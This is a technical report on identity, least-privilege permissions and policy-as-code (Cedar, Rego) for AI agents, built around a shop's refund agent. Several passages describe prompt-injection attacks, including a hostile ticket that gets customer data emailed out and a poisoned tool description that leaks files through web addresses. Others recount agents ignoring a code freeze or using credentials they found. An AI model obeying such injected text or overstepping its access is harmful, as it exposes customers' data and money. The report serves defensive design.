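Like the sorting agent, the refund agent takes tickets from a shared queue, so the shop gives it its own authority for that work. Customers can't delegate the right to issue refunds because they don't have it. But this agent can pay out money, so misleading it is more profitable. A customer might quote somebody else's order number and receive a refund for it, or learn what the other person bought. A system other than the model has to check that the order belongs to the customer who wrote the ticket.

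The shop needs delegation when an employee tells the agent to deal with a particular ticket. Suppose a trainee may answer customers but may not issue refunds. If the agent relied only on its own authority, the trainee could issue refunds by asking the agent to do it. Under delegation, the payment system checks both identities and refuses the refund. One agent can therefore need both its own authority and delegated authority, and its record should specify which applies to each kind of request.

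NIST's August post describes agents sent by customers as the harder problem, because a company has little or no control over how they identify themselves. If a customer gives her password to a shopping assistant and it asks for a refund, the shop sees an ordinary customer login. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops replacements for passwords, is exploring ways to link agents' credentials to a user's identity, but the work is at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords until a secure alternative is easy to use.

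### Whether agents are a new kind of identity

The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity industry group, had planned to extend its existing risk framework to agents. Its working group concluded that agents needed a separate one, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. John Fiske, who chairs the group, points out that anybody can create an agent without a standard process for issuing credentials. An agent has no fixed location, may exist for seconds or indefinitely, and can multiply through copying. Its capabilities can also change while its permissions stay the same, which is called "identity drift".

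Agents do differ from people in these ways, and people were the starting point for Kantara's framework, but this is much weaker evidence that agents differ from other software. Companies already run many short-lived copies of a program across several data centres, and any update can change what a program can do. Fiske also cites the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which about 700 OpenAI agents took part. The agents found working credentials and shared them. Attackers have long used credentials they happened to find, although the number of agents and their coordination made this case unusual.

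The stronger argument for a new category is that an agent, unlike an ordinary program, chooses its own steps. A reader commenting on NIST's August post concluded that existing IAM cannot simply be extended to agents, because permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. Permissions have the same limitation for employees, so companies restrict employees' access, check important decisions and keep records. They can do the same with agents, though they have less reason to rely on an agent's judgement.

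In another comment on the post, the identity company Hushmesh objected that anyone who trusts an agent also has to trust its operator's staff, key management and policy systems. When agents from several companies work together, each adds its own set of these dependencies. Hushmesh concludes that this requires a new technical foundation, which it is developing. It therefore has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the problem exists, and a better register inside one company does not solve it.

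Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, said more respondents to NIST favored evolving current standards than replacing them. That majority doesn't prove adaptation is better, but it is the sensible choice for the shop, which controls both the agent and its four tools. The shop can manage the refund agent with the systems it uses for other software, provided they label it as an agent so that stricter rules can apply.

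### What NIST asks for

At NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) runs the work on agent identity. The center builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. The work began with a concept paper, open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026. In it, Booth and colleagues proposed starting with agents inside companies and left out agents from untrusted outside sources.

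The paper consists largely of questions, including how to identify an agent, what counts as strong authentication for one, how to link an agent's actions to a human's authorisation, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection. It also asks how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. Its candidate answers are mostly existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, a framework for giving running software a cryptographically verifiable identity. Galluzzo said the NCCoE received about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached, and that it has since decided to cover consumers' agents too.

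The August post, which drew on those responses, argues that early users of agents are reviving habits that security specialists have spent decades trying to end. These include sharing logins, running agents in local user accounts, and giving agents long-lived keys or broad access. The keys are often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds one can use it. NIST thinks agents make broad access more dangerous because they try unexpected routes to a goal and may use any credential they come across.

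The last habit is relying too much on human approval. NIST compares it to an attack in which criminals send someone login requests until she accepts one to make them stop. An agent that constantly asks for permission can have the same effect on its user. If the shop required staff to approve every refund above €5, they would soon approve the refund agent's requests without reading them, including the few suspicious ones.

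NIST followed with ten principles on 27 October 2026, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which Harold Booth wrote with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE. Taken together, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they mean that each agent should have its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved as the stakes rise. Its actions should go into a record that it can't alter and that reveals any tampering.

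The tenets also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it tries to do. The refund agent might try to pay a customer €500, but the payment system should still reject any refund above €100 that a person hasn't approved. If the shop instead put the limit in the model's instructions, a misleading message that caused the model to approve the wrong refund could also cause it to ignore the limit. Replit's code freeze was also an instruction to the model, and it didn't protect the database.

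Biometric Update uses the confused deputy problem to show why the tenets have to work together. In the trainee's case, delegation lets the payment system identify who is making the request, and least privilege limits the powers the agent could misuse. Keeping policy separate from the model stops the trainee from talking the agent into changing the rules. The access decision must also be deterministic, so that the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer, however persuasively the trainee words it.

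The refund agent's record satisfies part of this, since it gives the agent a distinct identity and involves a person in refunds above €100. Making access temporary and protecting the log from tampering depend on how the shop builds and runs the system, because a record can't do either. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't fully meet every tenet.

In October, NIST and two other US agencies published advice on incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI. An executive of the security company Mitiga complains in a TechRadar opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the monitoring advice covers the model, its surrounding software, the host computer and the network but omits identities and access tokens. The criticism is useful to a company like the shop, though the agencies wrote the advice mainly for AI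 developers. An advisory by the National Security Agency deals more directly with access. The advisory warns that attackers can exploit permissions that a system checks only when an agent starts, according to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, on the website of the access-control vendor Permit.io.

The NCCoE now plans to test its approach in practice. FedScoop reports that in September the NCCoE outlined a demonstration of how to identify, authenticate and authorise agents in a DevSecOps environment, where the same automated process develops, secures and releases software. The setting is well chosen, since coding agents were involved in the incidents at Replit, Amazon and PocketOS. The project will eventually produce a practice guide with example systems and build details. In the meantime, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* invites comments on a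 rolling basis. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term NIST has used for AI since an executive order in September 2026 required federal agencies to use it.

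## Design: working out the smallest set of permissions

The register lists the refund agent's four tools, but the systems behind those tools may let the agent do far more than its job requires. The shop's existing payment key, for example, permits 12 operations (an invented number, like the agent's other figures). They include charging a card, downloading customer records and changing the bank account that receives the shop's takings. The agent needs only one of the 12, issuing a refund.

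### From tasks to permissions

The designer first lists the agent's tasks and the operations each one needs. For every operation, she notes the data it touches and sets limits on amount, rate and time. She then removes every tool and operation that isn't on the list.

The refund agent's one task, handling refund requests, requires all four of its tools. It needs the order's items, price, delivery date and any earlier refunds. It doesn't need the customer's home address, although the register includes addresses in the agent's data. The designer stops the order tool from returning the address and corrects the register. The amount and rate limits are already in place, so she adds only a time limit, which ends access to a ticket and its order when the ticket closes.

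It is better to start from the tasks than from the available tools, because ready-made tools come in bundles. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, found 177,436 public MCP tools on 19,388 servers (the programs that offer tools to agents), an average of about nine per server. A designer who connects a server for one tool may therefore get eight more.

Stein classed 36 percent of the tools as action tools, which change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. A language model classified the tools, and human checkers agreed with it on 81 percent of those they labelled. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27 to 65 percent over the 16 months studied. The download figures covered only about a fifth of the servers and counted installations, not tool calls, so they show what developers try out better than what agents do in daily use. Even so, a leftover tool now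 seems more likely to be able to do damage.

### Removing an operation or forbidding it

If the designer leaves all 12 payment operations in place and instructs the model to use only refunds, the restriction holds only as long as the model follows the instruction. The models at Replit and PocketOS did not reliably follow theirs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30 percent of cases.

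Models can do better when given a list of options. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, offered six leading models a choice between sets of permissions that would all complete a task. In 99 percent of 1,708 decisions, they chose a set for which no other sufficient set granted strictly less access. But choosing well from a prepared list is different from holding a broad permission and never misusing it. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, argues for removing credentials because an agent can't misuse one it doesn't have, however it reasons.

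Hiding a tool from the model is only part of removing it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited three software kits for building agents, including one for the payment company Stripe. By default, the kits let a developer choose which tools the model sees, but they don't check that each call and its values are authorised before running it. The shop could use such a kit to hide the card-charging tool, but the kit wouldn't stop a €5,000 refund.

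The key would still permit all 12 operations. A thief could use any of them, and so could an agent that found the key in a file and called the payment system directly, as PocketOS's agent did with Railway. The shop needs a new key that permits only refunds. If the payment company doesn't offer one, the shop can write a small program that holds the full key, accepts only refund requests and enforces the limits. The agent can call this program but never gets the key.

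### Safe permissions that are dangerous together

The refund agent's permissions are risky in combination, though none looks alarming alone. The agent can read text from strangers in tickets, look up private data in orders, and send emails outside the company. A stranger could write a ticket telling the agent to look up somebody else's order and email him the details. Any agent that can read private data, read untrusted text and send messages out is open to this kind of theft. Removing any one of those abilities prevents it.

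The third ability is easy to overlook because a tool that seems only to read web pages can also send data out in its requests. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that writes software documentation, using one tool server for files and another for fetching web pages. An attacker alters a tool's description to include an instruction to report the contents of each file the model reads. The model does this by fetching a page on the attacker's site with the file's text in the web address.

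The refund agent needs all three abilities, so the designer has to narrow them. The order tool returns only the orders of the customer whose account opened the ticket. The email tool always writes to the address on that account, so the model can't choose a recipient. An agent misled by a malicious ticket can then send the customer only her own data.

A check that looks at one call at a time can easily miss such combinations. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) notes that per-call permissions cannot detect sensitive content inside an ordinary message to an approved destination. Surapani and colleagues list how to limit accumulated access among the field's main unsolved problems. Noyan's proposed design prohibits certain combinations.

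The dangerous combination can also be spread across several agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) addresses this problem and proposes analysing at design time how different agents' permissions combine. Suppose the shop also has a newsletter agent that can email anybody. If the refund agent can pass text to it, a stranger could again use a ticket to get private data out of the company, even though the refund agent's own email tool is safe.

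After these changes, the refund agent's permissions are:

| Tool | Permitted operation | Data | Limits | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read ticket | Read | The ticket it is working on | Until the ticket closes | Editing, deleting and exporting tickets |
| Read order | Read | Items, price, delivery date and earlier refunds, for that customer's orders only | Until the ticket closes | Home addresses, other customers' orders, all changes |
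| Issue refund | Create a refund | A paid order belonging to that customer | Never more than she paid; above €100 only with a person's approval; 20 an hour across all copies | The other 11 payment operations |
| Send email | Send | The address on that customer's account | Until the ticket closes | Choice of recipient, attachments, reading the inbox |

### The rule for delegated work

The table sets out what the agent may do at most. When an employee gives it a ticket, the employee's own permissions matter too, and so does the task:

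effective permission = user's permission ∩ agent's permission ∩ task's permission

The symbol ∩ means intersection, which is what the sets have in common. Where the permissions are amounts, the lowest applies. Suppose Marta, a support manager, asks the agent to refund a €38 kettle that arrived broken.

| Operation | Marta | Refund agent | This task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Any order | The ticket customer's orders | The kettle order | The kettle order |
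| Edit orders | Yes | No | No | No |
| Issue a refund | Up to €500 | Up to €100 | Up to €38 | Up to €38 |
| Send email | Any customer | The ticket's customer | The ticket's customer | The ticket's customer |

Marta can edit orders, but she can't pass that permission to the agent. If she could, anyone who misled the agent while it worked for her could edit orders too. If the trainee asked instead of Marta, the third result would be nothing. Tickets from the shared queue have no employee attached, so the effective permissions are only those that the agent and the task have in common.

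The task's permission is the hardest to establish, because somebody has to define the task before hostile text can influence it. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding system that sets a limit on authority for the whole task before any text from the code repository or output from a tool is available. Any helper agents receive authority only within that limit. The refund agent can't follow this order exactly, because its task begins with a stranger's message. If the ticket gives the kettle's price as €90, the model may accept that figure. The shop should therefore take the price from the order record and the customer's identity from her login, and use the ticket only to learn what she wants.

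### Why OAuth scopes are often too coarse

An ordinary OAuth scope can't express the €38 limit. Like Priya's "read invoices", a scope for issuing refunds would name only a type of operation, a weakness that *Beyond OAuth* (2026) criticises. It would therefore allow any refund on any order.

Each service decides how finely to divide its scopes. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) counted 81 operations but only five scopes in Google's storage service, compared with 247 operations and 84 scopes in the messaging service Slack. Even Slack's permission to send messages typically covers everyone in the workspace. *OAuthHub* (2026) suggests that Google's scopes also don't divide data finely enough, so apps have to fetch more than they need and filter it afterwards.

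Rich Authorization Requests are an extension to OAuth that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023. With this extension, software can send a structured description of the access it wants. For the broken kettle, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "refund",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "identifier": "order-58213",
  "max_amount": { "currency": "EUR", "value": "38.00" },
  "purpose": "damaged item, ticket 7710"
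}
```

The type determines which fields the authorisation server expects, and the server must refuse an unknown type or a description that doesn't fit its type. The standard defines some common fields, including `actions` and `identifier`, but the service has to define others, such as the maximum amount and the purpose in this example. If the server approves the request, it attaches the description to the access token, and the payment system checks the agent's refund against that description.

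The payment system can check the order and the amount precisely, but for the purpose it can perhaps check only that ticket 7710 exists and concerns this order. It also has to record that it has paid the refund, or the agent could use the same token for a second one. The extension is useful only where both the authorisation server and the service support it. Otherwise, the shop has to enforce the amount in its own program in front of the payment system.

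### When there is no single smallest set

Sometimes two sets of permissions both suffice for a task, but each allows something the other doesn't, so neither is simply smaller. Xu used the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish to measure how often this happens. It affected about 30 to 33 percent of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, but only 3.2 percent of tasks built from Google's groups of related operations. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the rates don't measure how often deployed agents face the problem.

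One task was to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. The BigQuery scope permits 286 operations across 10 services, including some operations that change data. The alternative, a read-only scope, permits 565 operations across 27 services. The read-only scope is the better choice if the main concern is damage, and the BigQuery scope if it is a leak.

Official ratings may not be enough to choose between sets of permissions. Microsoft rates permissions from 1 to 4, and for one task it gives two alternatives the top rating, even though one reaches 355 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) and the other only 11. The designer should record which harm she was trying to limit, so that a later reviewer knows why she chose one set over the other.

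### Deriving permissions automatically

Working out permissions by hand takes time, and people get it wrong. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills, packages that add an ability to an agent, and confirmed that 6,590 had more privileges than they needed. Researchers have tried to automate the work by starting from a tool's code, the agent's plan or the user's past choices.

Bühler and colleagues work out permissions from the code of existing MCP servers. They took the 300 with the most stars on GitHub and were able to use 296. One language model read each server's code and documentation five times and listed the permissions the server needed from a fixed vocabulary, such as reading files or using the network. A second model merged the five lists. A separate program then runs the server in an isolated container and blocks any access that isn't on the merged list.

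The paper's abstract gives the accuracy of these lists as 80.9 percent, but this figure is based on only about 21 developers' verdicts. The researchers sent lists to the developers of 96 servers, and 74 percent didn't reply. About 17 developers accepted their list, four rejected it, and a few other lists were still under discussion. One developer who objected pointed out that his server never read local files.

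Bühler and colleagues also wrote their own lists for 48 servers, with one researcher writing each list, and these agreed with the generated lists on 787 of 816 decisions, or 96.5 percent. That figure overstates how well the model did, because most servers need only a few of the 17 capabilities and each one it correctly leaves out counts as an agreement. There were 23 omissions and six unnecessary permissions. The paper reports that the model found 96 percent of the needed capabilities, but with 23 omissions this would normally imply that the servers needed more than ten each. Judging by the generated lists for the full sample, they need about three each, in which case the model missed roughly one in seven. Somebody will usually notice an omission because it makes a tool fail, but an unnecessary permission can go unnoticed for years.

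The container also can't stop misuse within the permitted access. In one test, an altered tool description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another recipient, and the container allowed this because the request still went to an approved service. For the refund agent, a list of approved services would permit network access to the payment company whether the agent was issuing a refund or making a charge.

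MiniScope starts from the agent's plan. It looks up which scopes would allow each planned operation and selects the set with the lowest cost, which it measures by the number of operations each scope permits:

minimise Σ cost(s) × x(s)

Here x(s) is 1 if the program selects scope s and 0 if it doesn't. At least one selected scope must cover each planned operation. Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately doesn't always give the best total, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are each covered by more than one scope.

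Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten widely used applications, using requests written by a language model. They also asked five models to choose the scopes themselves. Commercial models matched MiniScope's answer in 70 to 83 percent of cases, and open-weight models in 20 to 34 percent. These figures measure agreement with MiniScope's own definition of cost. Xu notes that the paper doesn't discuss whether the best answer is unique, so some mismatches may be equally good answers.

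The more practical result is that six of the connectors the researchers examined, which link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations but needed only 32. It could modify and delete emails, although the interface described it as read-only. A designer can compare the access a connector requests with the access its tools need before approving it.

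MiniScope is vulnerable because it starts from a plan written by a model that someone may have misled. If a hidden instruction adds "delete this email" to the plan, MiniScope calculates the smallest permission that includes deletion and prompts the user to approve it. It then relies on the user to notice that something is wrong.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied how well people make such decisions. They showed 205 people in the United States imaginary requests, such as booking a flight, and asked which data an assistant could share. Some requests included data that the task didn't need. 97 percent of participants shared too much at least once, and none made the right choice for every item. When participants wrongly believed that the task needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78 percent of the time.

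The researchers then built a program to predict each person's decisions from their earlier ones and from those of similar people. It was right 85.1 percent of the time, but it approved 15.2 percent of the requests that the person had refused. Its accuracy rose to 94.4 percent when it made only high-confidence predictions, which left about three quarters of the requests for people to decide. For users with no history, its accuracy was 66.9 percent, slightly lower than if it had approved every request, because participants had approved about 69 percent of the requests in the data.

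Even perfect predictions would show only what a person would allow, which may be more than the task needs. The method suits a personal assistant handling its user's data better than the refund agent, which handles other people's data. None of the three methods would have produced the shop's table, since none sets a limit of €100 or ties an order to a ticket. They are more useful for checking a table that somebody wrote by hand.

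### Whether anyone can know an agent's needs in advance

The procedure assumes the designer can list the agent's tasks, but an agent chooses its steps as it runs. Wu and colleagues conclude that permissions granted once, at installation, are not enough for agents.

The usual approach is to set an outer limit early and narrow it for each task. The shop can rule out changes to its bank account before it sees tomorrow's tickets, because no ticket will require the agent to make them. Noyan's design gives each role a maximum set of permissions, and a classifier (a program that sorts tasks into types) selects from that set. In Bühler and colleagues' system, the list made beforehand might allow a server to read files, and the user specifies which folder when the agent runs.

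Granting permissions one step at a time may be almost as precise as planning the whole job in advance. Xu compared the two methods using 23,448 workflows on Google's services. In at least 98.8 percent of them, the step-by-step method arrived at the smallest set of permissions for the whole workflow. An agent that requests access as its needs become clear can therefore end up with little or no excess access, provided each request is for the smallest permission that will do.

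Permissions can also be too narrow. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* found that strict permissions based on an expected way of doing a task can block legitimate variations. For example, if the shop limited each refund to the exact price of one item, the agent couldn't refund the postage.

The protection an outer limit gives depends on what it excludes. The refund agent's limit excludes nearly everything dangerous. A general assistant may need to access all of a company's files, read incoming email and send replies, in which case its outer limit would allow the whole dangerous combination. Most of the protection would then have to come from narrowing the permissions for each task, which relies on a classifier or a person who can make mistakes. The objection is right about such assistants, but they still shouldn't be given the payment key. The company could also divide the work between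 one agent that reads outside email but can't open files, and another that opens files but can't send anything out. The division fails if the first agent can pass a stranger's instructions to the second and send out the answer.

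## Build: writing access rules as code and testing them before release

The payment system can't enforce a permission table written for people to read, so at build time developers turn each row of the refund agent's table into a rule that a program can evaluate. They test these rules before the agent handles a real ticket.

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) recommends policy as code, which means writing access rules in a formal language and keeping them apart from the program, so that people can version, test and analyse them. When a rule is written inside the program it governs, such as one that issues refunds, a developer can easily drop a "not" or nest conditions wrongly, an auditor has to read the program to find out who may do what, and every change to access requires changing the program. With policy as code, the program sends each request to a policy decision point,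 which evaluates the rules and returns allow or deny, and the policy enforcement point applies the decision.

### From a table row to a rule

Cedar is an open-source language for access rules, designed mainly at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A Cedar rule names a subject (which Cedar calls the principal), an action, a resource and any conditions. The table's row for issuing refunds becomes two rules:

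```cedar
// Refunds the agent may issue alone
permit (
  principal in AgentDesign::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"issueRefund",
  resource is Order
) when {
  resource.customer == context.ticketCustomer &&
  context.amountCents <= 10000 &&
  context.amountCents <= resource.refundableCents
};

// Larger refunds the agent may send to a person
permit (
  principal in AgentDesign::"refund-agent",
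  action == Action::"requestApproval",
  resource is Order
) when {
  resource.customer == context.ticketCustomer &&
  context.amountCents > 10000 &&
  context.amountCents <= resource.refundableCents
};
```

The principal is any running copy of the approved design, and the resource is an order. The agent can issue a refund without approval only if the order belongs to the customer who opened the ticket and the amount is no more than €100 (10,000 cents) or what remains refundable on the order, whichever is lower. The amount comes from the agent's tool call, and the other facts come from the shop's own systems, not from the ticket.

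Cedar denies every request that no `permit` rule covers, so the two rules don't need to mention charging cards or downloading customer records. It also has `forbid` rules, which override any `permit` rule. The shop could forbid all agents from changing its bank account, and the ban would still hold if somebody later carelessly wrote a rule permitting it.

Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so the shop needs a second rule that treats asking a person for approval as a separate action. If Cedar denies `issueRefund`, the enforcement point submits the same refund as `requestApproval`. If Cedar allows that, the refund goes to an employee.

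### Five test requests

Developers can now test the rules with invented requests whose correct answers they already know. In these five, the shop has not yet refunded anything on the orders.

| Request | `issueRefund` | `requestApproval` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 on the customer's €60 order | Allow | Not needed | The agent issues the refund |
| €80 on the same €60 order | Deny | Deny | Refused |
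| €40 on another customer's order | Deny | Deny | Refused |
| €150 on the customer's €200 order | Deny | Allow | A person decides |
| Any request from an unregistered agent | Deny | Deny | Refused |

In a good denial test, the request breaks one condition and satisfies the rest. The €80 request is under the €100 limit and concerns the right customer, so Cedar denies it only because it exceeds the €60 that remains refundable. If a developer deleted that condition, the test would fail and show which condition was missing. For the same reason, the unregistered agent should request a refund that would otherwise be valid.

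The five tests still miss some errors. If a developer typed `<` instead of `<=` before 10000, all five would pass, but the shop would refuse every refund of exactly €100. The shop therefore also needs tests at the boundaries, such as €100, €100.01 and the exact amount left on an order.

A larger gap is that Cedar evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. The agent could refund €150 on the €200 order as two payments of €75, and no employee would see either. Surapani and colleagues consider this accumulation problem unsolved in general, but the shop can solve this small case by adding the order's earlier refunds to the new amount before applying the €100 limit. The limit of 20 refunds an hour also needs a counter outside the rules.

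### What Cedar and Rego can express and prove

The main alternative is Rego, the language of a widely used decision point called Open Policy Agent (OPA). Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, chose it partly because it works with many existing systems, including Kubernetes and Terraform, which companies use to run and configure their servers. In Rego, the refund rules might look like this:

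```rego
package refunds

default decision := "deny"

valid if {
  input.agent.design == "refund-agent"
  input.order.customer == input.ticket.customer
  input.amount_cents <= input.order.refundable_cents
}

decision := "allow" if { valid; input.amount_cents <= 10000 }
decision := "ask"   if { valid; input.amount_cents > 10000 }
```

Rego is more expressive than Cedar. A Rego rule can return any value, so it can return "ask" as well as "allow" or "deny", and developers can define a shared condition such as `valid` once and reuse it. Cedar's designers deliberately left out features such as general loops.

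Rego also leaves it to the developer to deny requests by default. Without the line that begins with `default`, a request that matches no rule gets no answer, and Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy warn that some enforcement points may then let it through. Cedar denies such requests automatically, but *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that its engine ignores any rule that produces an error. Ignoring a broken `permit` rule can only lead to a refusal, but ignoring a broken `forbid` rule can allow a request that the rule was meant to block. Cedar's validator prevents most such errors by checking the rules against a schema, which describes the data they can use.

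Cedar's restrictions make it possible to prove properties of the rules. A tool translates the rules into logical formulas and passes these to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula. The developer states a property that should always hold, and the solver either finds a request that violates it or proves that none exists. Cutler and colleagues write that no earlier authorisation language had a translation that was accurate in both directions and always produced an answer. On their example applications, translating and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

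Suppose a developer at the shop asks the solver to check that every refund the agent issues alone is more than zero and at most €100. The solver would find a violation that all five tests missed, such as a refund of minus €40. Cedar allows negative whole numbers, and minus €40 is below both of the rule's limits. Depending on the payment system, a negative refund might charge the customer. If the developer adds the condition `context.amountCents > 0` and reruns the analysis, the solver would confirm that the property holds for every possible request.

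The usual tools for Rego check that rules compile and run them on examples, so they would catch the negative refund only if somebody wrote a test for it. With Cedar, somebody still has to state that refunds must be positive, but they don't have to guess which request breaks that rule.

Even Cedar's assurance comes partly from testing. The designers proved properties such as denial by default for a mathematical model of the language, then compared the model with the software on large numbers of random inputs. They found nearly two dozen bugs this way.

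In benchmarks by its designers, Cedar was 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, but this matters little for an agent because a language model takes much longer to write a tool call than either engine takes to evaluate it. The ability to prove limits is a better reason for the shop to choose Cedar, since the shop's rules are simple and control money. A company that already uses OPA could reasonably keep Rego and write more tests.

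### Rules written by language models

Few employees know either language, so teams may want a model to write the rules. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* promotes this option in the company's agent platform, where a team describes a Cedar policy in ordinary language and then reviews the result, which can contain many errors.

In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) asked two leading models to write Cedar policies for 375 invented scenarios, each with a written requirement and a schema, and allowed one attempt at each. GPT-6 Astra produced valid Cedar in 97.87 percent of cases but a fully correct policy in only 33.60 percent. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 100 and 30.67 percent. About two thirds of the policies were therefore valid Cedar but allowed something they shouldn't have or refused something they should have allowed.

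In one requirement, finance managers can pay invoices only during business hours. Each invoice needs prior approval unless the manager is on the company's network. If a model writes the network exception as a separate `permit` rule, managers on that network can also pay invoices at midnight. The policy is valid Cedar, and each rule looks sensible when read alone.

The error rate depends heavily on the scenarios. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, reports that when a model wrote Cedar directly, its policy matched the reference in 132 of 200 cases. In another of the paper's tests, an older model satisfied 85 of 100 tasks in one attempt. Failure rates in this group's work range from 15 to 69 percent. These tests all used prepared scenarios, so the figures don't predict how often a model would get a particular company's rules wrong.

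In AutoCedar, the system the paper describes, a reviewer (a person or another model) approves a short formal statement of each requirement. The system uses these statements to calculate the minimum the policy must allow and the maximum it may allow. A model then writes the policy, and the solver checks it against these limits. For any violation, the solver returns an example and an instruction to tighten or loosen the rules. This process raised the number of matches from 132 to 178. But AutoCedar returned 197 policies, so 19 passed all of its checks and still differed from the reference, because the limits they were checked against did not fully match the intended rules.

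Results for Rego are harder to interpret. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy used 372 access requirements from an existing dataset. A single prompt produced a correct policy for 15.3 percent of them, and a system that broke the work into steps did so for 50.3 percent. Most of the gap arose because the single prompt returned no policy at all for 295 requirements. On the 77 where both methods produced a policy, the single prompt was correct for 74.0 percent and the multi-step system for 90.9 percent. They counted a policy as correct if it compiled, met style rules and passed automatically generated tests, but those tests could contain the same misreading of the requirement as the policy.

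The kinds of error are more useful to the shop than the rates. With the single prompt, three of the five policies that needed an ownership condition lacked one. The same mistake in the refund rule would remove the check that the order and the ticket belong to the same customer, so the agent could refund anyone's order. The researchers also report that five of eight prohibitions lacked an explicit deny rule. Eight cases are too few for a reliable rate. Where a policy denies by default, the omission does harm only if another rule allows the action.

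*Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used models to write access policies for 228 real software projects from each project's code, comments and documentation. Different models wrote test requests from the same material. The policies gave the expected answer to 82.0 to 86.5 percent of requests in Cedar and 76.3 to 80.2 percent in Rego. These figures look better than Zhou and colleagues' because they count individual requests, while Zhou and colleagues count whole policies, which a single wrong decision makes incorrect. Faulty tests also caused some of the disagreements. People reviewed a sample of 390 tests and found 3 to 9 percent wrong, depending on the language.

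People also make mistakes in rules, but nobody has measured how many in a comparable way. Mostofa and colleagues found that 40.6 to 55.7 percent of the projects' own policies, depending on the language, failed the official validator. Failing the validator is weak evidence that a policy produces wrong access decisions. In one popular monitoring project, the policy files failed only because a configuration file was missing, and they passed once the researchers added it.

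Using a second model to review the first one's rules is a poor safeguard. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025), reasoning models read real cloud policies and predicted whether each would allow particular requests. They were right 59.1 to 67.9 percent of the time, where guessing would have scored 50 percent. Newer models may do better, but the shop has tests and a solver that can answer such questions exactly. A model can save time by drafting the rules, provided the draft goes through the same checks as any other.

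### The release pipeline

A release pipeline is a sequence of checks that runs whenever somebody changes the agent, and a failure at any step stops the release. For the refund agent, it has seven steps:

| Step | What it examines | What blocks release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Secret scanning | Code, configuration, prompts and every file the agent can read | Any working credential |
| 2. Tool manifests and versions | Each tool's name, description and inputs, and the exact versions of the tools and the model | Any difference from the approved copy, or a version that can update itself |
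| 3. Permission comparison | What the agent's credentials and rules permit, against the approved table | Any permission missing from the table |
| 4. Rule tests | The five requests and the boundary cases | A validation error or a wrong decision |
| 5. Formal analysis | The stated properties, for all possible requests | A counterexample, or no answer from the solver |
| 6. Attack tests | The whole agent, in a test environment | Any outcome on a list of failures agreed beforehand |
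| 7. Sign-off | The changes and the results of the other steps | No approval from the owner, or a change made after it |

The checks that need the least computation run first, because the attack tests may need hundreds of model runs. When the scan finds a credential, the developer must revoke it as well as delete it, because older versions of the file may still contain it. The next stage of the build covers how the agent gets credentials without storing them in files.

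A tool manifest is a file that lists an agent's tools and describes them to the model, so a changed description can change the agent's behaviour even if the tool's code stays the same. This is one form of tool-set drift, a change in what an agent can do because its tools or their descriptions changed after approval. The pipeline compares the manifest with the approved copy, and developers pin each tool to an exact version instead of accepting the latest. Pinning gives less protection when another company runs the tool on its own servers and can change it without changing the description.

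When comparing permissions, the shop should check what the payment company's system reports about the key as well as its own configuration file. The same check would probably have caught the excess permissions behind Amazon's outage.

The tests should check every condition in the rules, both when it is met and when it is violated. Automatically written tests often don't. In Mostofa and colleagues' study, each model's tests exercised between 53 and 78 percent of the conditions in the Cedar and Rego policies. OPA can report which lines of a policy the tests have run, so the pipeline can block a release with untested lines.

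Formal analysis needs two kinds of property, which Vatsa and colleagues call ceilings and floors in the AutoCedar work. A ceiling limits what the rules may allow, for example by ruling out refunds above €100 without approval. A floor states what the rules must allow, such as a €40 refund on the customer's own €60 order. Without a floor, a policy that refused every refund would pass the analysis.

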